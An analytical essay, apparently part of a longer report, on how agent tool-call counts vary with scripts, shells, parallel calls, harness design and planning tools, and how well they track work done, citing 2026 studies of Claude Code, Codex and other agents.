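With scripted calling, the model writes a program that uses the tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the example of finding which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. If the model calls the tools directly, it needs at least 22 calls: one to list the team, one for each member's expenses (20 in all), and at least one for the budget limits. It also has to read more than 2,000 expense items and add them up.

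Alternatively, the model writes a short Python program that lists the team, adds up each person's expenses and compares each total with the limit. The program runs in a sealed-off container and, whenever it needs a tool, pauses until the developer's software returns the result. The visible count is one call, and the model sees only what the program prints at the end, in this case the two or three people who overspent.

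The idea is older than this feature. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) connect it with CodeAct, a 2024 design in which an agent acts by writing executable code. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published earlier that November, notes that the internet company Cloudflare had reported similar findings under the name "Code Mode".

Programs can also make simple decisions and wait. In one example from Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, a program checks servers in three regions and stops at the first healthy one. Another program could watch a chat channel until someone announces that a software update is live. Without a program, the agent would have to alternate between tool calls and pauses, so a long wait would produce dozens of calls instead of one.

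However, a program can't replace the model when the next action depends on its judgment. Anthropic says programs are a poor fit for tasks in which the model has to think about each result before making the next call. In the bug fix, the model has to see the code and the failed tests before it can write a correction, so a careful agent needs at least two programs.

### The same repair, recounted

These differences alone can change the count for the bug fix several-fold. Every agent below finds and reads the same three files, changes the same two and runs the tests before and after.

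| Agent | What it does | Calls | Model invocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools, with a to-do list and a slow test | The original 8 calls, plus 2 to-do updates and 3 checks on a running test | 13 | 9–11 |
| Separate tools | Search; read three files; test; edit two files; test | 8 | 6 |
| Separate tools with batching | Search; read all three files at once; test; patch both files; test | 5 | 6 |
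| Shell only | Search and print the files; run the tests; patch both files and rerun the tests | 3 | 4 |
| Scripts | Search, print the files and run the tests; patch both files and rerun the tests | 2 | 3 |

The same repair therefore scores anywhere from 2 to 13, although the developer sent the same message and got the same result. (The number of invocations in the first row depends on whether the agent updates its to-do list in the same step as another call.)

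The difference between 2 and 3 calls comes from habit. A shell-only agent could also have run the tests in its first command, and two agents with identical tools can differ in how much they do in each call.

The count for a scripted repair depends on which calls are logged. If the two scripts use the agent's ordinary tools, the first makes five inner calls (a search, three reads and a test run) and the second makes three (two edits and a test run). A log can record the 2 outer calls, the 8 inner calls or all 10. OpenAI and Anthropic both record each inner call separately and identify the script that made it. Anthropic also counts each inner call toward the customer's rate limit.

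Researchers have to choose whether to count scripts or the function calls inside them. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares scripted with direct calling. In one example, the model has to calculate the circumference of a circle and the area of a square, which takes two direct calls or one script. The paper's scoring program extracts each function's name and inputs from the script's output, so it finds two calls either way.

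Calls made inside a script can be recorded only if the script calls registered tools. If it opens the files with ordinary Python commands and starts the tests itself, there are no inner calls to record, so the log shows 2 calls.

### Experiments with different tools

The recount assumes that an agent with different tools would do the same work in the same order. Real agents may not, so several experiments in 2026 changed the tools while keeping the models and tasks the same.

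*Is Bash All You Need?*, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with five sets of tools on two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany contained 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents contained 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The table gives the median number of calls per task for the two models combined. The count excludes anything that happened inside a shell command or script.

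| Tools | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tools | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Separate tools and a shell | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Shell only | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| Shell, with scripts saved for reuse | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Scripted calling of the separate tools | 8.8 | 9.5 |

Replacing the separate tools with a shell lowered the median number of tool calls by 9% on TheAgentCompany and 42% on APEX-Agents. The shell-only agents also scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher on TheAgentCompany and 5 to 7 points higher on APEX-Agents, so the lower counts don't mean that they did less.

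Scripted calling gives a cleaner comparison because its scores were close to those with separate tools. It reduced calls by 37% and 27%, far less than in Anthropic's budget example, where one script replaces at least 22 calls. The typical program contained about two tool calls, so most office tasks evidently don't consist of one long loop.

Counting the calls inside the programs could reverse the result. On TheAgentCompany, two calls in each of 8.8 programs would make about 18, compared with 14 for the agents that called tools directly. On APEX-Agents, the total would be 19, compared with 13. These are rough estimates because multiplying medians doesn't give an exact total. Some of the extra calls may have been retries, since only 65% of the scripted calls on TheAgentCompany reported success, compared with 93% of direct calls.

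Counting shell commands wouldn't reliably measure the work either. On TheAgentCompany, the shell-only agents put a median of 4 commands in each call. On APEX-Agents, they used 1.5 commands per call, but a typical call was 12 lines long, and 68% of calls contained a loop or another control structure. A loop that processes 500 rows of a spreadsheet would add only a few commands to the count.

The fourth set of tools tested whether agents can make their own coarser tools. The instructions encouraged the agents to save useful scripts and reuse them in later tasks. The median number of calls rose on both benchmarks, although a growing collection of scripts might be expected to reduce it. The effect depended on the model. On TheAgentCompany, the median number of shell calls fell from 11 to 10 for Opus 4.8 and rose from 14 to 18 for GPT-5.5.

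### When a coarser tool raises the count

The same change of tools can raise the number of calls for one model and lower it for another. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), Fan, Zhang and colleagues built a harness in which a shell could replace a full set of tools for reading, writing, searching and running commands. They tested four models on 500 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

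With only the shell, Nemotron-3 550B, the largest of three NVIDIA models, made 32% fewer calls on the repairs and 24% fewer on the command-line tasks. It also completed slightly more of both. With separate tools, it tended to make a small edit and then return to the same file, on average 4.6 times per repair, compared with 1.5 times with only the shell. Its largest edit in a typical repair grew from 18 lines with separate tools to 54 with only the shell.

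Without the separate tools, the mid-sized model, Nemotron-3 120B, could do the same things through the shell, but it took more steps. Its average number of steps rose from 77 to 101 on the repairs and from 70 to 96 on the command-line tasks, and its success rate fell slightly.

For the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, the average on the command-line tasks fell from 71 steps to 15. It fell because 66% of the runs failed when the model kept requesting tools that the harness no longer offered. An analyst who saw only the step count might have wrongly concluded that the shell suited the smallest model best.

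Fan and colleagues warn that removing the tools also changed the instructions and some automatic help. For example, after an agent changes a Python file with the editing tool, the harness checks the file for errors and adds the findings to the result. A shell-only agent has to run that check itself, so in this respect the editing tool does more per call than the shell. The experiment measures the combined effect of all these changes, and each model attempted each task only once per setting.

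They also tested a planning tool similar to a to-do list, with instructions for using it. The recount above only added two calls for to-do updates, but a list can also change what the agent does next. With planning turned on, Nemotron-3 120B made 43% more tool calls on the software repairs. Nemotron-3 550B made 25% fewer and Mistral Medium 3.5 made 23% fewer, mainly because they stopped rechecking finished work. Nemotron-3 30B made almost six times as many, because without a plan it often stopped before editing anything.

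Xu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of how tools are arranged. They had three models attempt each of 65 software repairs ten times with each of six tool sets, for 11,700 runs in total. They designed the sets to give agents much the same capabilities, and success rates were broadly similar. Agents that acted by writing Python took 41.6% fewer steps than agents with only a shell.

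The Python agents took about two-fifths fewer steps than the shell-only agents, though they could do little that the shell-only agents couldn't. The shell can also run Python programs, and when Xu and colleagues examined 100 of the Python agents' actions, they found that 97 were things the shell-only agents could do directly or commonly did by writing a script.

Another of their tool sets included a search tool that accepts questions in plain English. Each request starts a second agent, which runs its own shell commands until it finds relevant code. So the main agent's log can contain one search where a shell-only agent's log would contain several.

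### Tokens are a different measure

Many reports on scripted calling give the number of tokens used but not the number of calls made. Anthropic reported that average token use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared ordinary tool calls with "code mode" on three models and found that token use fell by 84% for Qwen, 70% for Gemma and 90% for Nemotron.

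Token use can fall for reasons that have little to do with the number of calls. Suppose an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from an online folder to a customer database. If it calls the tools directly, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out, which Anthropic estimates could add 50,000 tokens. A script can pass the transcript from one tool to the other without showing it to the model, but the visible count falls only from two calls to one.

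Where studies measured both, the changes didn't match.

| Change of tools | Test | Calls or steps | Tokens or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools to shell | TheAgentCompany | 9% fewer calls | 72% fewer tokens (Opus 4.8), 19% fewer (GPT-5.5) |
| Separate tools to shell | APEX-Agents | 42% fewer calls | 46% fewer tokens (both models) |
| Direct to scripted calling | TheAgentCompany | 37% fewer calls | 57% fewer tokens (Opus 4.8), 48% fewer (GPT-5.5) |
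| Direct to scripted calling | APEX-Agents | 27% fewer calls | 15% fewer tokens (Opus 4.8), 22% fewer (GPT-5.5) |
| Full tools to shell, Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-Bench Verified | 32% fewer calls | 53% lower cost |
| Shell to Python | Software repairs by Xu and colleagues | 41.6% fewer steps | 56.3% fewer tokens |

In the first four rows, the call figures are medians for both models combined, while the token figures are averages for each model. The comparison is therefore rough, but a 9% drop in calls clearly can accompany a much larger drop in tokens. Scripts reported to cut tokens by 80% may therefore cut calls by much less.

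The two measures can even move in opposite directions. An agent's tool descriptions take up space before any work begins, so Anthropic offers a search tool that loads them only when needed. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the initial text from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. But the agent has to search for a tool before using it, which adds a call.

Scripts can also cost more than they save. Anthropic found that scripted calling raised costs by about 8% and left scores unchanged on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent makes only one or two calls at a time. On a project-management test with 75 tools, scripted calling reduced billed input tokens by about 38%. Developers who want to keep costs down will therefore use scripts for some kinds of work and not others, which makes call counts harder to compare across kinds of work.

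### Cheaper agents can look less autonomous

Putting more work into each tool call can cut costs substantially, because an agent that does the same job in fewer steps rereads the conversation less often. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, a typical model invocation reread about 119,000 tokens of stored conversation to write 214 new ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend research into "denser or fused tool invocations", along with faster ways to approve and run tools.

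Such improvements reduce the calls needed per unit of work, so calls per turn can fall while people delegate more. Suppose a team's agent needs 8 calls for a repair, and developers ask for one repair per message. A year later, the agent writes scripts and needs 2 calls per repair, and developers trust it with three repairs per message. Calls per turn have dropped from 8 to 6, although each message delegates three times as much work.

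Calls that do more can also change how much a person supervises. In Claude Code's manual mode, the original bug fix needs four approvals. If the agent writes scripts, it needs only two, and the second covers the changes to both files and a test run. The developer has fewer chances to step in and more to judge at each one, so in this case a lower count would accompany looser supervision.

### Comparisons within one toolset

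Defenders of the count can reply that all this matters only when the tools differ. If two groups use the same tools, tool size can't explain why one has longer runs.

This reply works well for comparisons within the same period. Anthropic's finding that experts get more actions per prompt than novices comes from a single product, and the regression behind it controlled for month and model family. A new tool that reached everyone in the same month would have affected both groups. Tool size could still explain part of the gap if experts connected more tools of their own or more often told the agent to write scripts.

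The reply is weaker for trends because products change so often. Paixão and colleagues examined 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. They ran each release with the same test prompt and recorded the first request it sent to its main model, including its tool definitions. Claude Code alone had 494 releases between February 2025 and August 2026, about 27 a month.

Across the five agents, 29% of updates changed the instructions or tools, and the typical change affected only 0.6–2.0% of the request. In each agent, 5 to 10 updates accounted for half of all the editing. An analyst who knew when those updates came out could check whether the count jumped at the same time, which would suggest that the product had changed rather than its users.

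Some of the large updates changed the tools drastically. Version 2.1.69 of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding other tools, and the next version restored them a day later. Claude Code may have needed extra calls that day to find its usual tools. Over the whole period, its tool definitions grew from about 21,000 characters to 57,000. Length doesn't measure the number of tools, since one description alone took up more than 19,000 characters. But the wording of the definitions may also affect the number of calls, as Paixão and colleagues cite evidence that changing a tool's description can change how often a model uses it.

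Anthropic employees' longest runs more than doubled over six months within this period, so part of the increase could come from changes to Claude Code's tools. Those changes could also have limited the increase, in which case delegation grew more than the count did.

Agents may use identical tools differently depending on the task. When Mistral Medium 3.5 had the full set of tools in Fan and colleagues' experiment, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on the command-line tasks but only 40% on the software repairs. A team that moves from one kind of work to the other could see its count change even if its tools stay the same. Switching models has a similar effect, and Zhu and colleagues' logs, collected over roughly eight months, include 23 models.

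A more reliable approach is to measure the effect of product changes directly, by testing each new release on the same tasks with the same model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this with 35 releases of the coding agent Qwen Code. Paixão and colleagues report that tokens per task rose by about 70% in that experiment. Because the tasks and model stayed the same, the increase came from the product, not from people delegating more. A company that counted calls in the same way could correct its users' averages for changes in the tools. For example, if calls per turn doubled over a year but the fixed tasks also took 60% more calls, only a rise of about 25% would be left to explain (2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25).

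## How parallel calls and the harness change the count

Two agents with the same tools and job can also differ in how many calls they issue at once. Parallel calls reduce the number of steps but not the number of calls, as in the invented bug fix.

### Calls per step

In the logs Zhu and colleagues collected, a step contains 1.2 tool calls on average, with a median of 1, a 90th percentile of 2 and a 99th percentile of 4. The mean in SyFI's larger pool is 1.1. Parallel calls are therefore fairly uncommon, but the totals for the two products show that Codex issues more of them than Claude Code.

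| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 142,388 | 290,122 |
| All steps | 140,338 | 216,823 |
| Steps started by a tool result | 120,702 | 193,188 |
| Calls per step | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| Calls per step started by a tool result | 1.18 | 1.50 |

Claude Code averages 1.01 calls per step, but it may still regularly issue calls in parallel, because the last step of a user turn normally contains only a reply, which lowers the average. An agent that made eight calls one at a time would take nine steps and average 0.89 calls per step.

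The last row corrects for this. A step started by a tool result normally follows a step that made at least one call, so the number of steps started by tool results roughly equals the number of steps with calls. By this estimate, Claude Code makes about 1.2 calls per step that contains any, and Codex about 1.5.

### Differences between models

Models differ in how often they make calls in parallel, even in the same harness. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave six models 423 programming problems. The models had to write code and prove that it met its specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They had one tool for searching a library of proven mathematics and another for submitting code to the proof checker. Each attempt ended when a submission passed or after ten steps.

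The table gives the average number of calls in an attempt that lasted all ten steps.

| Model | Searches | Submissions | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 3.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.8 | 1.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.9 | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |

GPT-5.4 issued three searches at once in 77% of its search steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued two at once in 82%. Gemini 3 Flash issued more than one in only 8%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always made one call per step. All six models had the same tools and the same number of steps, so the twofold range in calls comes from the models' behavior.

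Flash-Lite made the fewest calls but submitted the most proofs. It made fewer than half as many calls as GPT-5.4 but more than twice as many submissions, because it seldom searched first. No model submitted two proofs in the same step, although the harness allowed it. Searches can run in parallel, but after a failed proof the model needs to see the error before it can write a better one.

These habits also change the effect of a limit. GPT-5.4 made 21 calls within a limit of ten steps. If Yao had set the limit at ten calls instead, GPT-5.4 would have reached it within five steps, while nothing would have changed for Flash-Lite.

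### Speculative reads

An agent that issues calls in parallel may also make calls it would have skipped if it had waited for each result. Suppose the date bug is in one of five files, each equally likely. An agent that opens them one at a time until it finds the bug makes 3 calls on average ((1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5), in 3 steps. An agent that opens all five at once makes 5 calls in 1 step. The second agent makes two-thirds more calls but decides what to open only once, while the first decides again after each wrong file.

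Such speculative reads can be sensible. Rereading the conversation at each step was the largest cost in Zhu and colleagues' logs, so saving two steps may be worth two unnecessary reads. But the unneeded files stay in the conversation, and the model rereads those too.

Some of GPT-5.4's searches were probably speculative in this sense, since it sent the second and third queries before receiving the first one's results.

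Counting steps instead of calls would avoid the inflation, but it would make the agent that read all five files look like it did a third as much as the other agent. Reporting both numbers (5 calls in 1 step, or 3 calls in 3 steps) shows how many calls each agent made and whether it made them in parallel.

### One model in several harnesses

The harness can change the count even when the model and the tasks stay the same. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, in the shell-only mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. One of their tests used 45 software repairs that human annotators expected to take at least an hour. Nobody sent a message after the initial request, so each attempt was a single user turn.

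| Steps per repair | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (mean) | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (mean) | 104 | 141 | 88 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (median) | 103.5 | 106.5 | 56 |

Each of these models took 1.6 to 1.9 times as many steps in the harness with the most steps as in the one with the fewest. GLM-5.3-Flash's tool calls varied about as much, averaging 98 per repair in Claude Code, 84 in mini-SWE-agent and 59 in OpenCode. Parallel calls explain almost none of this variation, because the model made 1.05 to 1.11 calls per step in all three.

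A fixed conversion factor can't correct for the harness, because the factor depends on the model. Claude Code took 1.6 times as many steps as OpenCode with GLM-5.3-Flash, 1.2 times as many with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.8 times as many with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It took more steps than mini-SWE-agent with GLM-5.3-Flash but fewer with the other two models. The harness's effect on token use also depends on the model. The doubling that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found for Kimi K3 didn't occur for GLM-5.3, which used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in all three harnesses.

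The number of steps varies even between runs with the same setup. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code three times on the same 45 repairs, and the median number of steps was 34, 32 and 39. The differences between harnesses in the table are much larger than that, although the reruns used a different model. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools gave medians of 31 and 28 in two runs, and removing its shell gave 26. Comparing only the run with 31 to the unmodified run with 39 could greatly overestimate the effect of removing the file-editing tools.

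The extra steps made little difference to what the agents produced. Liu and Han compared which files the agent edited in pairs of attempts at the same repair, on a scale where 1 means the same files. For five models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, pairs in different harnesses averaged 0.79 and pairs in the same harness averaged 0.80. Switching harnesses changed whether a repair passed or failed in 13% of repairs at the median, the same as running the test again.

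Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a wider range in *CodeTracer*, which converted runs of five models in four harnesses to a common unit based on executed commands. The averages were 19.9 steps for mini-SWE-agent, 24.7 for Terminus 2 (a harness for command-line tasks), 41.2 for SWE-agent and 43.9 for OpenHands, another open-source coding agent. That is a 2.2-fold range, with success rates between 32.8% and 38.3%. This comparison is harder to interpret, however, because the four harnesses' runs were not fully matched by task and model, and some of the range may come from that mismatch.

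*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compares three agent designs using the same models and questions. One is a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and looks at the result. The other two plan before acting, and one of them also divides the work among several agents. The two planning designs made fewer calls than the simple loop but recovered from errors more often on the harder questions.

One way to avoid the problem is to run every model in a single harness, as *Claw-Eval* (2026) does. It excludes commercial products because they differ in tools and retry rules and change with each release. A shared harness makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't make their calls equivalent. Yao's six models shared a harness and still ranged from 10 to 21 calls.

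### Instructions and planning

A harness combines many design choices. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses, leaving each one's instructions, tools, context management and stopping rules as its developers had set them. It notes that a difference between two harnesses therefore "cannot be attributed to one design decision". Experiments that change one component at a time are more informative about which choices matter.

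The harness's standing instructions affect whether the agent acts at all. Paixão and colleagues quote a change to Google's Gemini CLI meant to stop it from making changes "when simply asked a question". If the change worked, some user turns that used to contain edits would now contain only read calls, or no calls. The median number of calls per turn could fall even though people were asking for the same things.

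Instructions can also change which calls an agent makes without changing how many. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code and Codex real programming tasks with and without context files, which describe a project's conventions and tests. In one project, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, although these averages come from only a few tasks. Across all the projects, the files had no significant effect on Claude Code's number of tool calls, and Codex made about 32 calls with or without them.

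Planning has larger effects, but they depend on the model and the task. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the planning tool increased Nemotron-3 120B's calls on software repairs but reduced them by 23% on command-line tasks. A company that added planning to its product could therefore see calls per turn rise for some customers and fall for others.

Planning can also change how many calls go into each step. With planning, the smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, made 5.7 times as many calls on the software repairs in 3.9 times as many steps, so calls per step rose by 46%. This may be partly because the model updated its plan in the same step as another call. For the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, calls per step hardly changed.

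Another common setting lets the model reason before it acts. When Liu and Han turned this off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the median number of steps rose by 22% in Claude Code and 40% in OpenCode but fell by 8% in mini-SWE-agent.

### Automatic continuation and stopping

A run also gets longer if the harness keeps the agent going when it would otherwise stop. For example, when a response is cut off at its maximum length, Claude Code automatically prompts the model to continue, while OpenCode doesn't.

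Liu and Han saw the effect with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a larger set of 447 repairs. Responses broke off in 52 of the Claude Code runs, and nearly all of those runs continued. Responses also broke off in 38 of the OpenCode runs, but 34 of those runs ended there, typically after about 11 steps. In 32 of the 34, the agent hadn't changed any files.

The researchers then added Claude Code's automatic prompt to OpenCode and reran 41 repairs that had failed in this way. The number of steps rose by 23%, and the success rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The extra steps came from a change in the software, while the tasks and the level of human oversight stayed the same.

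If a model wrote text without calling a tool, Yao's harness prompted it to keep using the tools. In Codex or Claude Code, the same text would normally have gone to the person and ended the user turn. A model that often pauses to report its progress could therefore have much shorter runs in a commercial product than in a test harness.

Some harnesses have rules for stopping an agent that isn't making progress. After five identical calls in a row, Fan and colleagues' harness adds a reminder to try something else, and it ends the run after eight identical calls that fail. Without such a rule, an agent might repeat the same call until it reached a step or time limit or filled the model's context.

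Unproductive steps can account for much of an agent's token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. They link the gap in tokens to steps in which the agent neither edits a file nor issues a new command. Repeating an old command in such a step still adds to the number of tool calls.

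### Claude Code and Codex in everyday use

The best everyday data on two products come from Zhu and colleagues' logs, in which Codex made roughly 16 calls per user-initiated step and Claude Code roughly 7. These figures can be split into two parts:

calls per user turn ≈ steps with calls per user turn × calls per step with calls

Claude Code averages about 6.2 steps with calls per user turn and 1.18 calls in each of those steps, or about 7.3 calls per turn. Codex averages about 10.4 steps with calls and 1.50 calls in each, or about 15.6 calls per turn. Codex therefore makes 2.1 times as many calls but takes only 1.7 times as many steps with calls. Parallel calls explain some of the difference between the products, but most of it would remain if the researchers had counted steps instead.

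The rest could come from the harness, the model, the users or their tasks, and the logs can't be used to separate these. Claude Code ran only Anthropic's models, mostly Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex ran only OpenAI's, mainly GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so changing the product also meant changing the model.

The groups of users differed too. Of the 43 developers, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so 16 used both. Comparing only those 16 would rule out differences between people, but the same person may send long jobs to one product and quick questions to the other. The published logs don't include the text of the requests, so an analyst can't match similar tasks.

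Changes over time within one product raise a similar problem, because the model and the harness often change within months of each other. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) notes that developers often report worse results after a harness update but blame the model. They could also credit the model for longer runs that the harness caused. Testing successive harness releases with the same model and tasks, as in the Qwen Code experiment, avoids this mistake.

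### Are tool calls comparable across agents?

Khatri's study of context files lists tool calls, running time and output tokens as "portable" measures, meaning that researchers can compare them across agents. The list does not include turns.

Khatri excluded turns as a measure after a mistake in choosing the tasks. A program sorted tasks by effort and labeled those with fewer than 30 turns trivial. Codex records one completed turn per session, however much work it does, so the program labeled every Codex task trivial. It wrongly dropped eight tasks that had each taken between 18 and 51 tool calls and about 7 to 20 minutes. Sorting by tool calls instead restored them.

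This is a good reason not to compare turns between the two products, since "turn" means a different unit in each. The mistake also shows that within Codex, you can tell large jobs from small ones by their tool calls but not by their turn count.

Thirty calls in Codex may not represent as much work or independence as 30 calls in Claude Code. The counts would be comparable only if similar work produced similar numbers of calls in both, and Liu and Han found that a single model can make 59 calls in one harness and 98 in another. Khatri's correction illustrates the problem on a small scale. A threshold of 30 calls would still have excluded one of the eight tasks, which had only 18, so the threshold had to change along with the unit.

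In Khatri's experiment, Codex made fewer calls than Claude Code and had a slightly lower success rate, but Khatri warns that any such gap is confounded, partly because the agents received the context files in different ways. In Zhu and colleagues' everyday logs, by contrast, Codex made more calls. Which agent makes more calls therefore depends on the models, users and tasks, and neither result gives a general rate for converting one agent's call count into the other's.

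The study's main comparisons don't need such a rate, because they compare each agent's runs with and without a context file. They only require a call to mean roughly the same thing across runs of the same agent.

Zhu and colleagues identified individual model invocations in both products' logs, so a researcher with similar logs could replace turns with steps as easily as with tool calls. Codex's record of one turn per session therefore isn't a reason to prefer tool calls to steps, either.

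## Whether more calls mean more work

Khatri used tool calls to separate large Codex jobs from small ones, so within one agent a higher count can reflect more work. How well it does so depends on what "work" means. The word has at least four possible meanings here, which are easy to tell apart in the invented bug fix.

| Sense of work | In the bug fix |
|---|---|
| Operations performed | The searching, reading, editing and testing |
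| Computing effort | The time and tokens that the model and its tools use |
| Difficulty for a skilled person | How long a programmer would need for the same repair |
| Useful results | A program that reads dates correctly |

More tool calls don't always mean more work. An agent can use a lot of computing with a single call, such as a command that starts a six-hour simulation. It can also make many calls without fixing anything, for example by searching 50 files for a bug that is actually in the data.

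Many of the relevant studies count steps or model messages instead of tool calls. In everyday use, agents average only slightly more than one call per step, so these results should mostly apply to tool calls for comparisons within one agent. They are less likely to apply for comparisons between different agents.

### Operations and output

The amount of text an agent writes per call varies a lot. Anthropic's June 2026 study reports both words of output and actions per prompt, so dividing the first by the second gives a rough figure for words per action.

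| Sessions | Actions per prompt | Words per prompt | Words per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical novice | 5 | 600 | 120 |
| Average | 10 | 2,400 | 240 |
| Typical expert | 12 | 3,200 | 270 |

An expert's prompt leads to 2.4 times as many actions as a novice's but more than five times as much text. If text is a fair measure of how much the agent did, counting actions understates the gap between experts and novices by more than half.

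Most of the difference in words per action seems to come from experts working on different tasks. In Anthropic's regression, the gap in actions between novices and experts shrinks to about 41%. Output rises by 13% with each level of expertise, or 63% over four levels, so experts produce about 16% more output per action (1.63 ÷ 1.41). Among comparable tasks, the number of actions therefore only slightly understates the difference in output. Words are also an imperfect measure of work, since a long explanation can accompany a one-line repair.

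A single action by an agent operating a desktop computer is often tiny. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several websites. Clicks made up 27.4% of the agents' actions, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0% and waiting 13.9%. Each counts as one action, so a click counts the same as a terminal command that converts a whole video.

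### Time and computing effort

Tool calls differ even more in how long they take. Zhu and colleagues compared each group's share of calls with its share of total tool time.

| Calls | Share of calls | Share of tool time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, under 1 second | 70% | under 1% |
| Claude Code, over 1 minute | 4.9% | 92% |
| Codex, under 10 seconds | 88% | 12% |
| Codex, over 1 minute | 3.1% | 61% |

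If Claude Code had made every sub-second call twice, its number of calls would have risen by 70% and its tool time by less than 1%. Similarly, if each test run in the bug fix took a minute and each of the other six calls took half a second, the two test runs would account for a quarter of the calls and 98% of the tool time.

Long calls don't always involve much computing, because the Claude Code times can include the wait for a person's approval. A call that starts a subagent can also take minutes, but the subagent is working during that time.

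The cost of running the model varies much less from step to step. In the same logs, a step at the 99th percentile cost about ten times as much as the median step ($0.72 compared with $0.07), while a tool call at the 99th percentile took about 700 times as long as the median call (3.6 minutes compared with 0.3 seconds). The number of steps is therefore a much better guide to the model's cost than to the time its tools take.

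*ProjDevBench* (2026), which had five models build whole software projects in Claude Code, supports this. The rank correlation between the number of turns and the number of tokens was 0.90 across problems. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put things in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A "turn" here is one exchange between the agent and its environment.)

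The relationship between calls and work can disappear when the setup changes. *OSWorld 2.0* ran two Claude models in two setups, one that limited them to one call per step and one that allowed several.

| Model and setting | Calls per task | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, one call per step | 318 | 150,500 | about $36 | 13.9% |
| Opus 4.7, several calls per step | 597 | 150,000 | about $34 | 18.2% |
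| Opus 4.8, one call per step | 191 | 259,500 | about $76 | 18.5% |
| Opus 4.8, several calls per step | 482 | 224,000 | about $72 | 20.6% |

With several calls per step, Opus 4.8 made 2.5 times as many calls, yet it wrote less text and cost slightly less. An estimate of computing effort based on calls would have more than doubled.

### Difficulty for a skilled person

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) assumes that longer runs reflect more complex tasks. Studies that measure difficulty separately support this, but only loosely.

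In *OSWorld 2.0*, two annotators estimated how long each task would take a skilled person. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks estimated to take under 30 minutes, and on none of those estimated to take over two hours. The share of tasks that averaged 301–450 steps rose from 18.9% for the short tasks to 42.9% for the long ones. However, nearly four-fifths of the short tasks still averaged more than 150 steps.

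The number of steps also grows much more slowly than human time. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the 2-minute median in the original OSWorld benchmark, but agents took only about eight times as many steps. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks' average step counts come from different models and *OSWorld 2.0* stopped agents after 500 steps.

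*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) gives an example of a harder task taking more steps because the agent did more work. SWE-agent, using the same DeepSeek model for both repairs, solved one that people had rated easy in 10 steps and one they had rated medium in 15. It went straight to the faulty file in the easy repair, but in the medium one it had to search for the fault, and it also added tests for unusual cases.

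Larger studies measure the size of a task instead of rating its difficulty. *Interlock* (2026) covers 3,278 tasks and counts the separate requirements a finished result must meet. *ProjDevBench* measures task size by the size of a human-written solution.

| Number of turns compared with | Source | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the result | *Interlock* | 0.36 |
| Files supplied at the start | *Interlock* | 0.04 |
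| Files in the human solution | *ProjDevBench* | 0.41 (not significant) |
| Lines changed in the human solution | *ProjDevBench* | 0.31 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.36 is modest. If both measures followed normal distributions, the task with more requirements in a random pair would take more turns about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

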